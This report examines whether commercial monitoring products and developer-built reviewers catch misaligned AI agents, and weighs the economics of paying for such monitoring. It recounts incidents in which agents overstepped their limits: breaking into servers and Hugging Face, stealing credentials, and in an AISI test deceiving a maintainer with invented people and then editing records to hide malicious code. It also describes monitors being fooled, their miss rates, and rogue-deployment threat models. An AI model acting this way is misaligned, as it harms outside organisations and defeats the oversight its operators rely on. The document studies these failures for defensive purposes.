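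The case provides little evidence about covert misalignment. The agents flooded a server, scanned a network and wrote down their plans in plain language. A model trying to escape its overseers' notice would have had reason to avoid all of this, and the same tools might have recorded much less. The case does show that security teams can miss misbehaviour that agents barely hide.

Companies also may not be able to count on agents to report each other. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR looked for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did so.

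OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, though METR says it knows of no important removals that the report doesn't disclose. The investigators couldn't run the main model. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so they couldn't examine the earlier warnings. They also couldn't examine the July 19 attack on OpenAI's systems. They took no payment. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

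There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model was lying, but says it might have missed it. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people rests partly on this model's work, so it is less certain than the figures on how many agents took part.

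### A faster response at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

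Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate comes from a difficult exercise with few restrictions, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

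None of this raised an alert at AISI. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so messages to a software site would have looked like ordinary traffic. On the morning of July 28, three days after the unauthorised activity began, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Few programs have a legitimate reason to use such a network, so the transfers were easy to recognise as suspicious.

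The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, before working out what had happened. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models while it investigated. OpenAI, by contrast, had responded to its June 27 alert by asking whether the run needed to stop.

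AISI's task was easier than OpenAI's in some ways. It had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI also received its alert on a Tuesday morning and had evidence of harm to an outside project almost immediately.

AISI acknowledges that it was relying on general security monitoring, which detected the activity only afterwards. Real-time monitoring of the exercise could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner, and AISI is now introducing it. Meanwhile, people outside the institute had prevented some of the possible harm. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment.

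This case is closer to covert misalignment than OpenAI's because the agent deliberately deceived people. But it deceived the people it was trying to manipulate, and AISI doesn't report that it tried to deceive the staff running the test. AISI also can't say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a simulation.

### Incidents without an alarm

Some agents reached real systems without any known security alert. OpenAI (2026) describes a test by Irregular, the company that built the simulated firm MegaCorp. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model mistook the real site for part of the test and attacked it. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident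 on July 29, but OpenAI doesn't report how it was discovered.

A monitor that read the model's reasoning might have accepted its mistaken belief, as some of Anthropic's monitors would have in a similar case. Checking for internet connections would have been simpler and more dependable. If a test is supposed to be offline, any successful connection is a fault, whatever the model believes or intends, and conventional network tools can detect it without analysing the model.

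Anthropic had similar incidents. In July, it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's search of stored transcripts could find harm that no security tool had flagged, but only after the runs had ended.

The delays in the table run from the earliest related activity that investigators have dated to the moment when someone noticed the signal.

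| Incident | Signal | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, late May** | Staff saw the message board and forbidden internet access | About two weeks after the first request on the board | None described |
| **OpenAI, June 27** | Security tool flagged a port sweep | One day after agents gained administrator rights | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
| **OpenAI, July 5** | Alert after a server outage | Nine days after agents gained administrator rights | Server offline the same day, tests restarted on July 7 |
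| **Hugging Face, July 11–13** | Several weak signals, sorted by a language model | Up to two days after agents took the first data | Access cut off on July 13, affected machines rebuilt |
| **OpenAI, July 19** | Security tool flagged unusual identity-related calls | Eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began | Runs stopped from five and a half hours after the alert, link to Hugging Face found the next day |
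| **AISI, July 28** | Security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers | Up to three days | All runs stopped within an hour of the alert |
| **Anthropic, 2026** | Search of stored transcripts | Found after the runs had ended | Monitoring extended to most other internal use of its most advanced agents |

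## Do the new products for watching AI agents look for misalignment?

Most of these products look for hijacked agents, leaked data and agents that staff run without permission. They may still stop a misaligned model when it does something an outside attacker would also do. Two model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, offer products that come closer to looking for misalignment, because a second model compares what an agent is about to do with what the user asked for. But these products don't check most of an agent's ordinary work, and the best evidence of a model's intentions usually stays with the developer.

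### Four things a product can read

Some products scan a company's computers and cloud accounts to build an inventory of its agents and the tools, logins and permissions each one has. This helps the security team find agents it doesn't know about. An inventory can't show that an agent is misbehaving, but it can reveal unnecessary permissions. If a model turns out to be faulty, the company can also use the inventory to find where it is using that model.

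Filters search a model's inputs for known ways of hijacking an agent, and its outputs for passwords, customer records and other sensitive data. Input filters are designed to catch harmful instructions written by someone else, so they have nothing to detect when the fault lies in the model, though an output filter may still stop a leak.

Behavioural baselines use the analytics that companies already apply to staff accounts to track things such as which tools an agent uses and how often. They are better suited to detecting an agent that an outsider hijacks partway through deployment than one that has had the same fault since its first day.

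A reviewing model checks an agent's transcript, or a single proposed action, against the user's request. It doesn't need to assume who is to blame. When the coding agent opened the browser's password file, a reviewer could have detected the mismatch, because the developer had only asked why a web page was failing its tests.

### What four security vendors offer

According to CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), the company's Falcon AIDR (AI detection and response) finds the agents and AI tools that employees use, checks for more than 200 hijacking techniques, and blocks or disguises confidential data. The company mentions misalignment once, as a way for agents to "accidentally cause breaches". The example that follows is a hijacking, in which criminals planted malicious add-ons in a public registry. In a later example that fits misalignment better, CrowdStrike's analysts saw an agent try to finish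 a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files on a public site.

In July, CrowdStrike planned to have its endpoint software identify agents, give each one a risk score and connect every prompt to the programs and files it led to. That would give analysts a record of what the user had asked for, which Elastic's analysts lacked when they found the tunnel on a developer's Mac. In CrowdStrike's own example, an analyst traces the activity to a malicious add-on and blocks it across the company. If the problem comes from the model itself, there is no add-on to block, and the company has to decide whether to stop using the model.

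Palo Alto Networks sells a similar product, Koi, which groups an agent's activity into sessions. According to the company's *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026), each session shows the user's account, the models and add-ons involved, and a timeline of commands, opened files and blocked actions. Administrators can write rules that forbid an action or make the agent ask the user first. If a model proved misaligned, the record of which model ran in each session would help a company trace what that model had done.

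Koi also checks whether add-ons do what their descriptions claim and looks for ones that collect secrets or send out data without permission. This is close to a test for covert misalignment, but Palo Alto Networks applies it to add-ons, not to the models that use them. The company's announcement doesn't discuss harm that starts in the model.

Splunk wants customers to monitor agents with the behavioural analytics they already use for insiders. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, notes that logins and permissions show who acted and whether the action was allowed, but not whether anyone expected it. Choosing what to compare an agent with is difficult, because human standards would produce a large number of false positives, while standards for ordinary automated programs might miss real anomalies.

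Sharad's examples of risky agents are ones that somebody has misconfigured, manipulated, given too much access or nudged outside their role. These problems all start outside the model. Splunk's software might still flag a misaligned agent that starts to behave differently from its peers, unless those peers are copies with the same fault. The article advertises training sessions at a Splunk conference, and the last session ends with the product catching a simulated attack, so the article is better evidence of what Splunk intends than of how well the method works.

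Microsoft goes furthest in treating agents as insiders, and its *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) compares them directly to human insiders. The company automatically sets up a "Risky Agents" policy for agents built on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity passes certain thresholds. By default it only detects, and Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* says nothing affects users until the customer turns on a further feature. itelio's *Microsoft Purview for agents* says the agent features require one of two subscriptions.

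Microsoft also has a template for risky use of AI, which covers only the agents that an administrator adds. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, the template detects prompt injection, responses that draw on protected material, and sensitive information in prompts or responses. If an agent sends data out of the company, the software also starts scoring its other activity. An agent that leaked a document would therefore set off an alert whatever its motive, but one that wrote a dishonest report containing nothing confidential would not.

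Coverage also depends on who made the agent. In November 2025, Microsoft said that its inventory included agents from other companies, but that its risk levels applied only to agents built with Microsoft's own tools.

Specialist start-ups describe much the same adversary. In *Rethinking Security*, Darley, who co-founded the agent security company Geordie AI, lists the new risks as prompt injection, poisoned data, excessive permissions, impersonation and agents created without approval.

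None of these vendors gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate for the features described. Without the false-positive rate, a buyer can't estimate what share of the alerts would be true.

### A second model that approves or refuses

OpenAI and Anthropic built their products mainly to spare users constant permission requests, which lead many users to approve without reading or to turn the requests off. In both companies' products, a second model answers the requests instead.

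OpenAI's version, auto-review, works alongside a sandbox in which Codex can read files, edit a set folder and run local commands. For anything more, such as connecting to the internet, a separate Codex agent reads a shortened transcript and the exact request, then approves or refuses it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

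Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, but sends riskier actions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, and the second is slower and rechecks whatever the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead them to approve something dangerous.

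Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, an outsider has hijacked it, or it is misaligned. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two because it had real examples of them, and said it didn't currently see misalignment in practice. It argues that blocking a dangerous action works whatever the cause.

Anthropic uses "misaligned" here only for a model that pursues a goal of its own. An agent that takes a password without permission in order to finish its task would count as overeager. Auto mode does target one common kind of misalignment if the term is used more broadly to mean pursuing ends that nobody intended.

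OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues warn more bluntly that customers should not think of auto-review as "a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions may not reveal them in those requests. They recommend combining auto-review with other methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's default rules both list searches for credentials among the actions to block. Either reviewer might therefore stop the theft of the developer's passwords, provided that the step reaches it. Neither would normally examine the other version of the story, in which the agent edits a test so that the broken page passes, since that edit is routine work inside the project. Anthropic lets such edits through because developers can inspect them later in the project's history, which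 leaves the problem to code review.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Unlike the security vendors, both developers have published error rates.

| Product | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto-review** | Synthetic cases of overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| **Auto-review** | Synthetic hijackings that ran code, exposed secrets or uploaded data | Missed 0.7% |
| **Auto-review** | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |
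| **Auto mode** | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| **Auto mode** | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| **Auto mode** | 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |

The companies used different tests, so these figures don't show which product is better. The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

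In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's second check reduces interruptions for users but lets more overeager actions through. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second check cut the false positives by a factor of about 20 but raised the misses to 17%. A product that blocked one harmless action in 12 would probably have few users, so the commercial version catches fewer overeager actions than the first check alone would.

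Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But their attention also faded during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

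The test closest to misalignment came from Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some of the attacks involved threats to safety, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic had never had access to.

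BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports far worse results from another stress test, which used 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as cancelling a task or restarting a service. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because earlier rules had allowed them. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did review.

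Those scenarios deliberately included both specific and vague user requests, and the agent ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Claude model labelled the actions as dangerous or harmless, with some human checking. The difference between 17% and 81% still shows how much a miss rate depends on which dangerous actions the tester chooses. A buyer shouldn't expect any single figure to hold for a misaligned model, since nobody has yet collected a large number of such models' actions.

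Both products also change what happens after an alert. When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false positive leads to one retry instead of taking ten minutes of an analyst's time, so these products can still work at error rates that would overwhelm a security team.

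The disadvantage is that a true positive may also end in a retry. If a misaligned model tries something harmful, gets refused and carries on with its work, the company has prevented one harm but won't learn that the model is misaligned unless somebody studies the refusals. OpenAI looks for cases where Codex tries to game its reviewer, but an ordinary customer might never read the log.

### What outside vendors can't see

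A security vendor's product usually has access to an agent's actions and messages. The company that trained the model can also read its raw reasoning and measure its internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it produces each word.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that in almost every setting it studied, monitoring a model's reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs.

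Even customers who buy from the developer don't get a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Auto-review leaves out Codex's hidden reasoning, and auto mode leaves out everything Claude writes except its actions. But Anthropic's classifier became worse at judging overeager behaviour when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary, because a model may reveal a bad intention in its reasoning while its actions look harmless, or the other way round.

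The gap is smaller for models that show users their full reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A company that runs an open model on its own computers could in principle examine the model's internal activity too, though most security teams probably lack the skills.

OpenAI also looks for different things in its own agents than vendors look for in their customers' agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists deception, cheating and sabotage among the targets of the company's chain-of-thought monitoring, alongside data theft and destructive behaviour. Deception, cheating and sabotage can look like ordinary work from outside.

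IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its staff's coding agents over five months. The monitoring raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to review. No alert reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

In the discussion under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI said that several monitors, including older models, check each run. This gives some protection if one monitor has the same fault as the agent. OpenAI also said that the main misalignment it sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it.

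### The cost of reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system with several stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The investigators use more computing power for more serious concerns.

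The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, although this varies a lot by type of work. OpenAI requires it when its most capable models use tools in training or tests, and whenever its Astra models use tools.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

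Anthropic's auto mode is much cheaper than the checks OpenAI now applies to its own riskiest work. Anthropic says its classifier uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and in August it stopped charging for them on most of its subscription plans. The checks that developers sell are thus considerably lighter than OpenAI's internal ones. Outside vendors couldn't copy those internal checks for a closed model at any price, because they can't access the model's internal activity.

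People disagree about how much protection the extra money buys. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be very effective. It notes that Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, found that AI analysis of the attack was often wrong or missed key details. But the investigators had to reconstruct how more than a thousand agents influenced each other, which is harder than noticing that one agent plans to stray from its task.

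Küsters raises a more serious objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which is that detecting a problem in a single run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. OpenAI's five months of monitoring show that a company can keep the number of alerts manageable at that scale, but not how many cases the monitor missed.

The advantage of reading a model's reasoning may also shrink. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the company is becoming less able to rely on this method.

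### What METR found inside four developers

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used those models. METR assessed whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

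According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected agents to become substantially more capable of rogue deployments within months.

The reassuring part of that conclusion holds only if the company investigates and then acts. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

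METR found that the developers' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic played the part of a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

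A model's written reasoning serves as its version of those notes. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so it judged that doing what the researcher did would be very difficult for them. This holds only if a monitor reads the reasoning. A security vendor that sees an agent's actions and messages is closer to the position of the monitors the researcher defeated.

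The assessment also gives some support to Anthropic's decision to tune auto mode to overeager agents. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power.

### Access and independence

A developer that monitors its own model sees more than any outside monitor would, but it has the most to lose, because evidence of misalignment can delay a release or drive customers to a competitor. The developer also decides which behaviour counts as severe and which results to publish.

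Anthropic's comparison of its product with OpenAI's shows how a developer's choices can shape a result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review against hijacking attempts. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of their success. Anthropic disclosed this, and noted that OpenAI had since updated auto-review. The test covered only hijacking, so it doesn't show how either product would handle a misaligned model.

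So far, though, AI developers have been more open about their products' weaknesses than security vendors have been. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number", and OpenAI told customers that auto-review wouldn't protect them from scheming. Security vendors don't have their own models to defend, but they want to sell monitoring, and they are under little pressure to publish error rates if their competitors don't.

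An outside vendor still has two advantages that a developer can't easily match. Its records stay outside the developer's control, and it can watch models from many companies at once. CrowdStrike claims that detecting an anomaly in one customer's agent will help protect every other customer. This could be especially useful against a fault that every copy of a model shares. For now, CrowdStrike presents the idea as a defence against attackers.

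Vendors also do business with developers. OpenAI names CrowdStrike among the outside advisers that helped check its understanding of the attack. A company that buys CrowdStrike's product because it is independent of developers should know about this relationship, though it doesn't mean that CrowdStrike would overlook a fault in an OpenAI model.

Outside assessors with inside access can combine some of the advantages of outsiders and insiders. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such assessments protect against blind spots. But these assessments depend on the developer's cooperation, and METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI lasted weeks or days, while a monitor has to run all the time. METR also acknowledges that the developers it has worked with give it model access and tokens, which it uses in its research.

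## What will customers pay for, and where does their interest stop?

Customers will pay to prevent harm that costs them money, such as a deleted database. They have much less reason to pay to prevent harm that falls on other people or that nobody would notice. What they will pay for varies among ordinary companies, AI developers and governments, because each loses different things when an agent misbehaves.

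### Three buyers and their losses

Suppose an ordinary company rents a model to work as an agent on its files and customer records. If the agent deletes a live database, the company loses sales while its systems are down and pays people to restore them. If the agent leaks a product design, a competitor may benefit at the company's expense. A leak of customers' personal details is partly an externality, since the customers have to deal with any fraud that follows, but the company may still lose their business. The company's own financial interest is therefore enough to make it want protection from all three.

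The same company has little reason to find out whether the model is at fault. Suppose an agent tries something strange and a filter stops it. The company can easily restart the task or switch to another model, while a proper investigation might take days of skilled work. If the investigation found a fault, every other customer of that model would benefit without having paid for it.

An AI developer has more to lose. If its agents take over its servers, as OpenAI's did in July, it has to repair the servers. If agents sabotage research meant to make its next model more capable, the developer wastes time and computing power and may fall behind its competitors.

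The harm from sabotaged safety research, by contrast, would fall mostly on people other than the developer. Suppose an agent helping to test a new model alters the analysis so that the model looks safer than it is. The developer releases the model on schedule and earns money from it. If the model later misbehaves, its users and possibly many others bear most of the harm. The developer would pay for some of this through lawsuits and lost customers, but a company can't lose more than it owns, so it would never bear the full cost of a very large disaster.

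A government agency that uses AI agents can lose secrets or have a public service stop working, so it buys monitoring for its own networks, much as a company does. Governments also have a duty to protect the public, so they are the only buyers that ought to count harm to everyone. In practice, an official who buys security software for a ministry has a budget for that ministry's computers. A government that wanted to prevent sabotage inside a private AI company would probably use laws rather than its own purchases.

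| Buyer | Losses it bears itself | Losses that fall mainly on others |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary company** | Deleted databases, leaked product designs | Fraud against customers after a leak, hidden weaknesses in software it sells |
| **AI developer** | Damaged servers, slower research | Sabotaged safety research, attacks by its agents on other organisations |
| **Government agency** | Leaked secrets, interrupted services | Harm to people and organisations outside its own systems |

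Economists noticed the general problem long before AI agents existed. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a White House report by the Council of Economic Advisers, warned that externalities may lead private companies to invest less in security than would be best for society. It called this underinvestment "rational". A company may judge its own interests correctly and still spend less than is best for the public.

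### How much is it worth spending?

A formula from the economics of security shows how large the gap could be. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that wants to protect some information. Without further spending, an attempt to breach it succeeds with probability v. The potential loss is L, which already takes into account the chance that anyone makes the attempt. In the simplest version of their formula, spending z dollars lowers the probability of a breach to

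v ÷ (az + 1)

where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The net benefit of the spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

[v − v ÷ (az + 1)] × L − z

Each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the dollar before it. The company should stop when the next dollar would save exactly one dollar, which happens when avL ÷ (az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

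z = (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a

If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the company should spend nothing.

The same formula can describe monitoring for AI agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unmonitored agent has a 50% chance of causing serious harm (v = 0.5) and that the first $100,000 of monitoring halves that chance (a = 0.00001 per dollar). If the harm would cost the company $10 million, the company should spend about $607,000 on monitoring, which would reduce the chance of harm to about 7%.

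Now suppose the same harm would cost society as a whole $1 billion. The best amount to spend would be about $7 million, and the chance of harm would fall to about 0.7%.

The loss to society is 100 times the loss to the company, but it justifies only about 11 times as much spending, because monitoring has diminishing returns. But if the company spends only the $607,000 justified by its own loss, society's expected loss is about $71 million. Another $6.4 million of monitoring would reduce that to about $7 million, saving society about $10 on average for each extra dollar spent.

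The gap can be much wider under other assumptions:

| Invented case | Best spend for the company | Best spend for society |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting example** | $607,000 | $7 million |
| **The company bears only $200,000 of the loss** | Nothing | $7 million |
| **Monitoring is 100 times less effective per dollar** | Nothing | $61 million |
| **The chance of harm is 1% instead of 50%** | Nothing | $900,000 |

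The second row resembles sabotaged safety research, where the developer bears only a small part of the loss. The third resembles harm that looks like ordinary work. Existing tools detect such harm poorly, so a buyer may sensibly buy none, even though the harm to society would justify a large effort to develop better ones.

Gordon and Loeb also showed that, for two broad families of such formulas, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. In the starting example, the company spends about 12% of that loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the same model, repeats the 37% limit. This limit caps the spending a security chief could justify by the company's own losses alone.

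Gordon and Loeb did not intend the formula for public assets or catastrophic losses, so the billion-dollar case is outside its scope. The formula assumes that the buyer cares only about the average result, but a society especially anxious to avoid a disaster would spend more than $7 million. It also treats the threat as fixed, whereas a covertly misaligned model might react to the company's defences. Gordon and Loeb left out the case in which one investment protects several assets with related risks, as when every copy of a model has the same fault.

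Most importantly for misaligned AI, the formula covers how much a company spends, but not which harms it spends to prevent. The company in the example could put the whole $607,000 into software that stops agents from stealing passwords, and nothing into checking the code they write. A subsidy that raised its budget to $7 million wouldn't help much if the company bought more of the same software.

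### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that private and public interests overlap enough for some companies to make money by reducing the most serious risks. The argument concerns tools for AI that can automate safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take a human expert six months or more. Hobbhahn considers it less clear for far more capable systems.

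Hobbhahn expects companies to use huge numbers of agents and to want to know how those agents fail. He estimates that IT security makes up about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety could become similarly large, though it could stay much smaller if alignment turns out to be easy. Some failures that researchers had predicted in theory now happen to ordinary customers in a milder form. His example is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a database.

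Sales also bring data and funding that a non-profit struggles to get. Customers supply large amounts of real data about how agents fail, and Hobbhahn guesses that investors provide money faster than philanthropists do. He expected a safety organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

The argument also depends on a second condition, transfer, which means that learning to handle today's failures makes a company better at handling more dangerous ones later. Hobbhahn distinguishes between transfer over time, from current AI systems to future ones, and transfer between problems. For example, a customer may buy a monitor to prevent leaks of private data, while the vendor hopes the same methods will eventually detect a scheming model.

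Hobbhahn argues that companies that care only about profit would probably develop such products too late. Most security products improve after attacks, but a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time. Vendors therefore need people who understand the danger in advance, and most of those people work at non-profits or AI developers.

He also warns that a company might get "pulled sideways" by whatever sells best. It might begin with safety tests for AI developers, find that they pay more for tests of what their models can do, and gradually switch. Or it might find too few AI developers to support a business, and start selling ordinary companies products that have no clear connection to the original danger.

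People inside such a company could easily miss the change, and Hobbhahn admits he worries about this happening to him. Each step towards profit comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run, for example that a company learns to build better monitors in general by building monitors for other failures. That may be true, but it is the transfer argument itself, and founders could defend their decisions this way whether or not they had drifted.

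Hobbhahn calls monitoring the most obvious candidate for a product that is both useful and profitable, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since Apollo Research now builds monitoring products for coding agents.

One commenter on the post was less worried about drift, arguing that successful start-ups often change their product at least once, so founders should first find something that sells and then return to safety with more money and a larger team. This might work, but by then the company would have customers, staff and investors who depended on the first product. Another commenter argued that alignment work can pay for itself, because an AI system that is more reliable and easier to control is worth more to its users. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice.

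### Do lessons from today's failures transfer?

Commercial security controls are most likely to be useful against misaligned AI if they work without anyone judging the agent's intentions. Hobbhahn gives access control as one example, and the evidence on identity tools supports him.

The tools that support a monitor should transfer too. A company needs to collect transcripts, match them with the actions that followed, alert the right person and stop an agent quickly. During the July attacks, OpenAI had no tool to stop all tests of one kind at once. If a vendor built such a tool to prevent runaway computing bills, the tool would also be useful against misaligned agents.

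Judging which behaviour is wrong is harder to carry over. Anthropic's auto mode provides some encouraging evidence, because Anthropic tuned it mainly to overeager agents and honest mistakes, yet it caught most of the more malicious attacks that Apollo Research had written. But its miss rates varied widely between tests. A vendor whose monitor works well on one customer's failures therefore can't assume it will work on another's, let alone on covert misalignment.

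Customer feedback is also biased toward problems that customers notice. Customers complain when an agent deletes their database, and the vendor can use the complaint to improve its monitor, but the vendor gets no complaints about sabotage that nobody has noticed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take 90 obviously harmful actions and 10 well-hidden ones. A monitor catches 80% of the obvious actions and 10% of the hidden ones, or 73 in all. After a year of feedback, it catches 95% of the obvious actions and still only 10% of the hidden ones, or about 87 in all. The vendor can truthfully advertise a better product, but the monitor is no better at catching the actions that a covertly misaligned model would be most likely to take.

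How well today's monitoring works on future systems depends on how much they resemble current ones. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate research to be a larger version of today's systems, with some further breakthroughs. He also expects agents to keep using readable forms such as code when they interact with other systems, even if people can no longer read the agents' reasoning. Monitoring actions could therefore stay useful for longer than monitoring reasoning, though METR's exercise at Anthropic suggests that monitoring actions would catch less.

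A vendor could test transfer directly by comparing versions of its monitor from before and after a year of customer feedback, with both set to raise the same number of false alerts. It would run them on attacks that the monitor's developers had never seen, including some disguised as ordinary work. If the newer version caught more of the disguised attacks, the vendor had learned something from the feedback that transferred. If it improved only on the failures that customers already report, Hobbhahn's central premise would look weak for that product.

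### What if the models improve?

Vendors that sell filters against hijacking depend on models remaining easy to hijack. AI developers are trying to fix that weakness, and a single new model could make a filter unnecessary. In the test Anthropic commissioned, Claude models resisted nearly all hijacking attempts even without auto mode, which leaves little for an outside filter to catch. Developers also build checks into their own products, as Anthropic does with auto mode, so an outside vendor has to persuade customers to pay for something extra.

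Losing the filters themselves would do little harm to the detection of misaligned AI. But vendors often sell them with an inventory of agents and a record of what each agent did. If customers cancel the whole product because hijacking has become rare, they lose both.

Fewer visible failures could also reduce demand for monitoring in general. In the invented example, the company stops spending once the chance of harm falls to 1%, although society would still benefit from $900,000 of monitoring. And customers could easily misread a record with few obvious mistakes. The model may be well aligned, but a covertly misaligned model would also have reason to avoid such mistakes.

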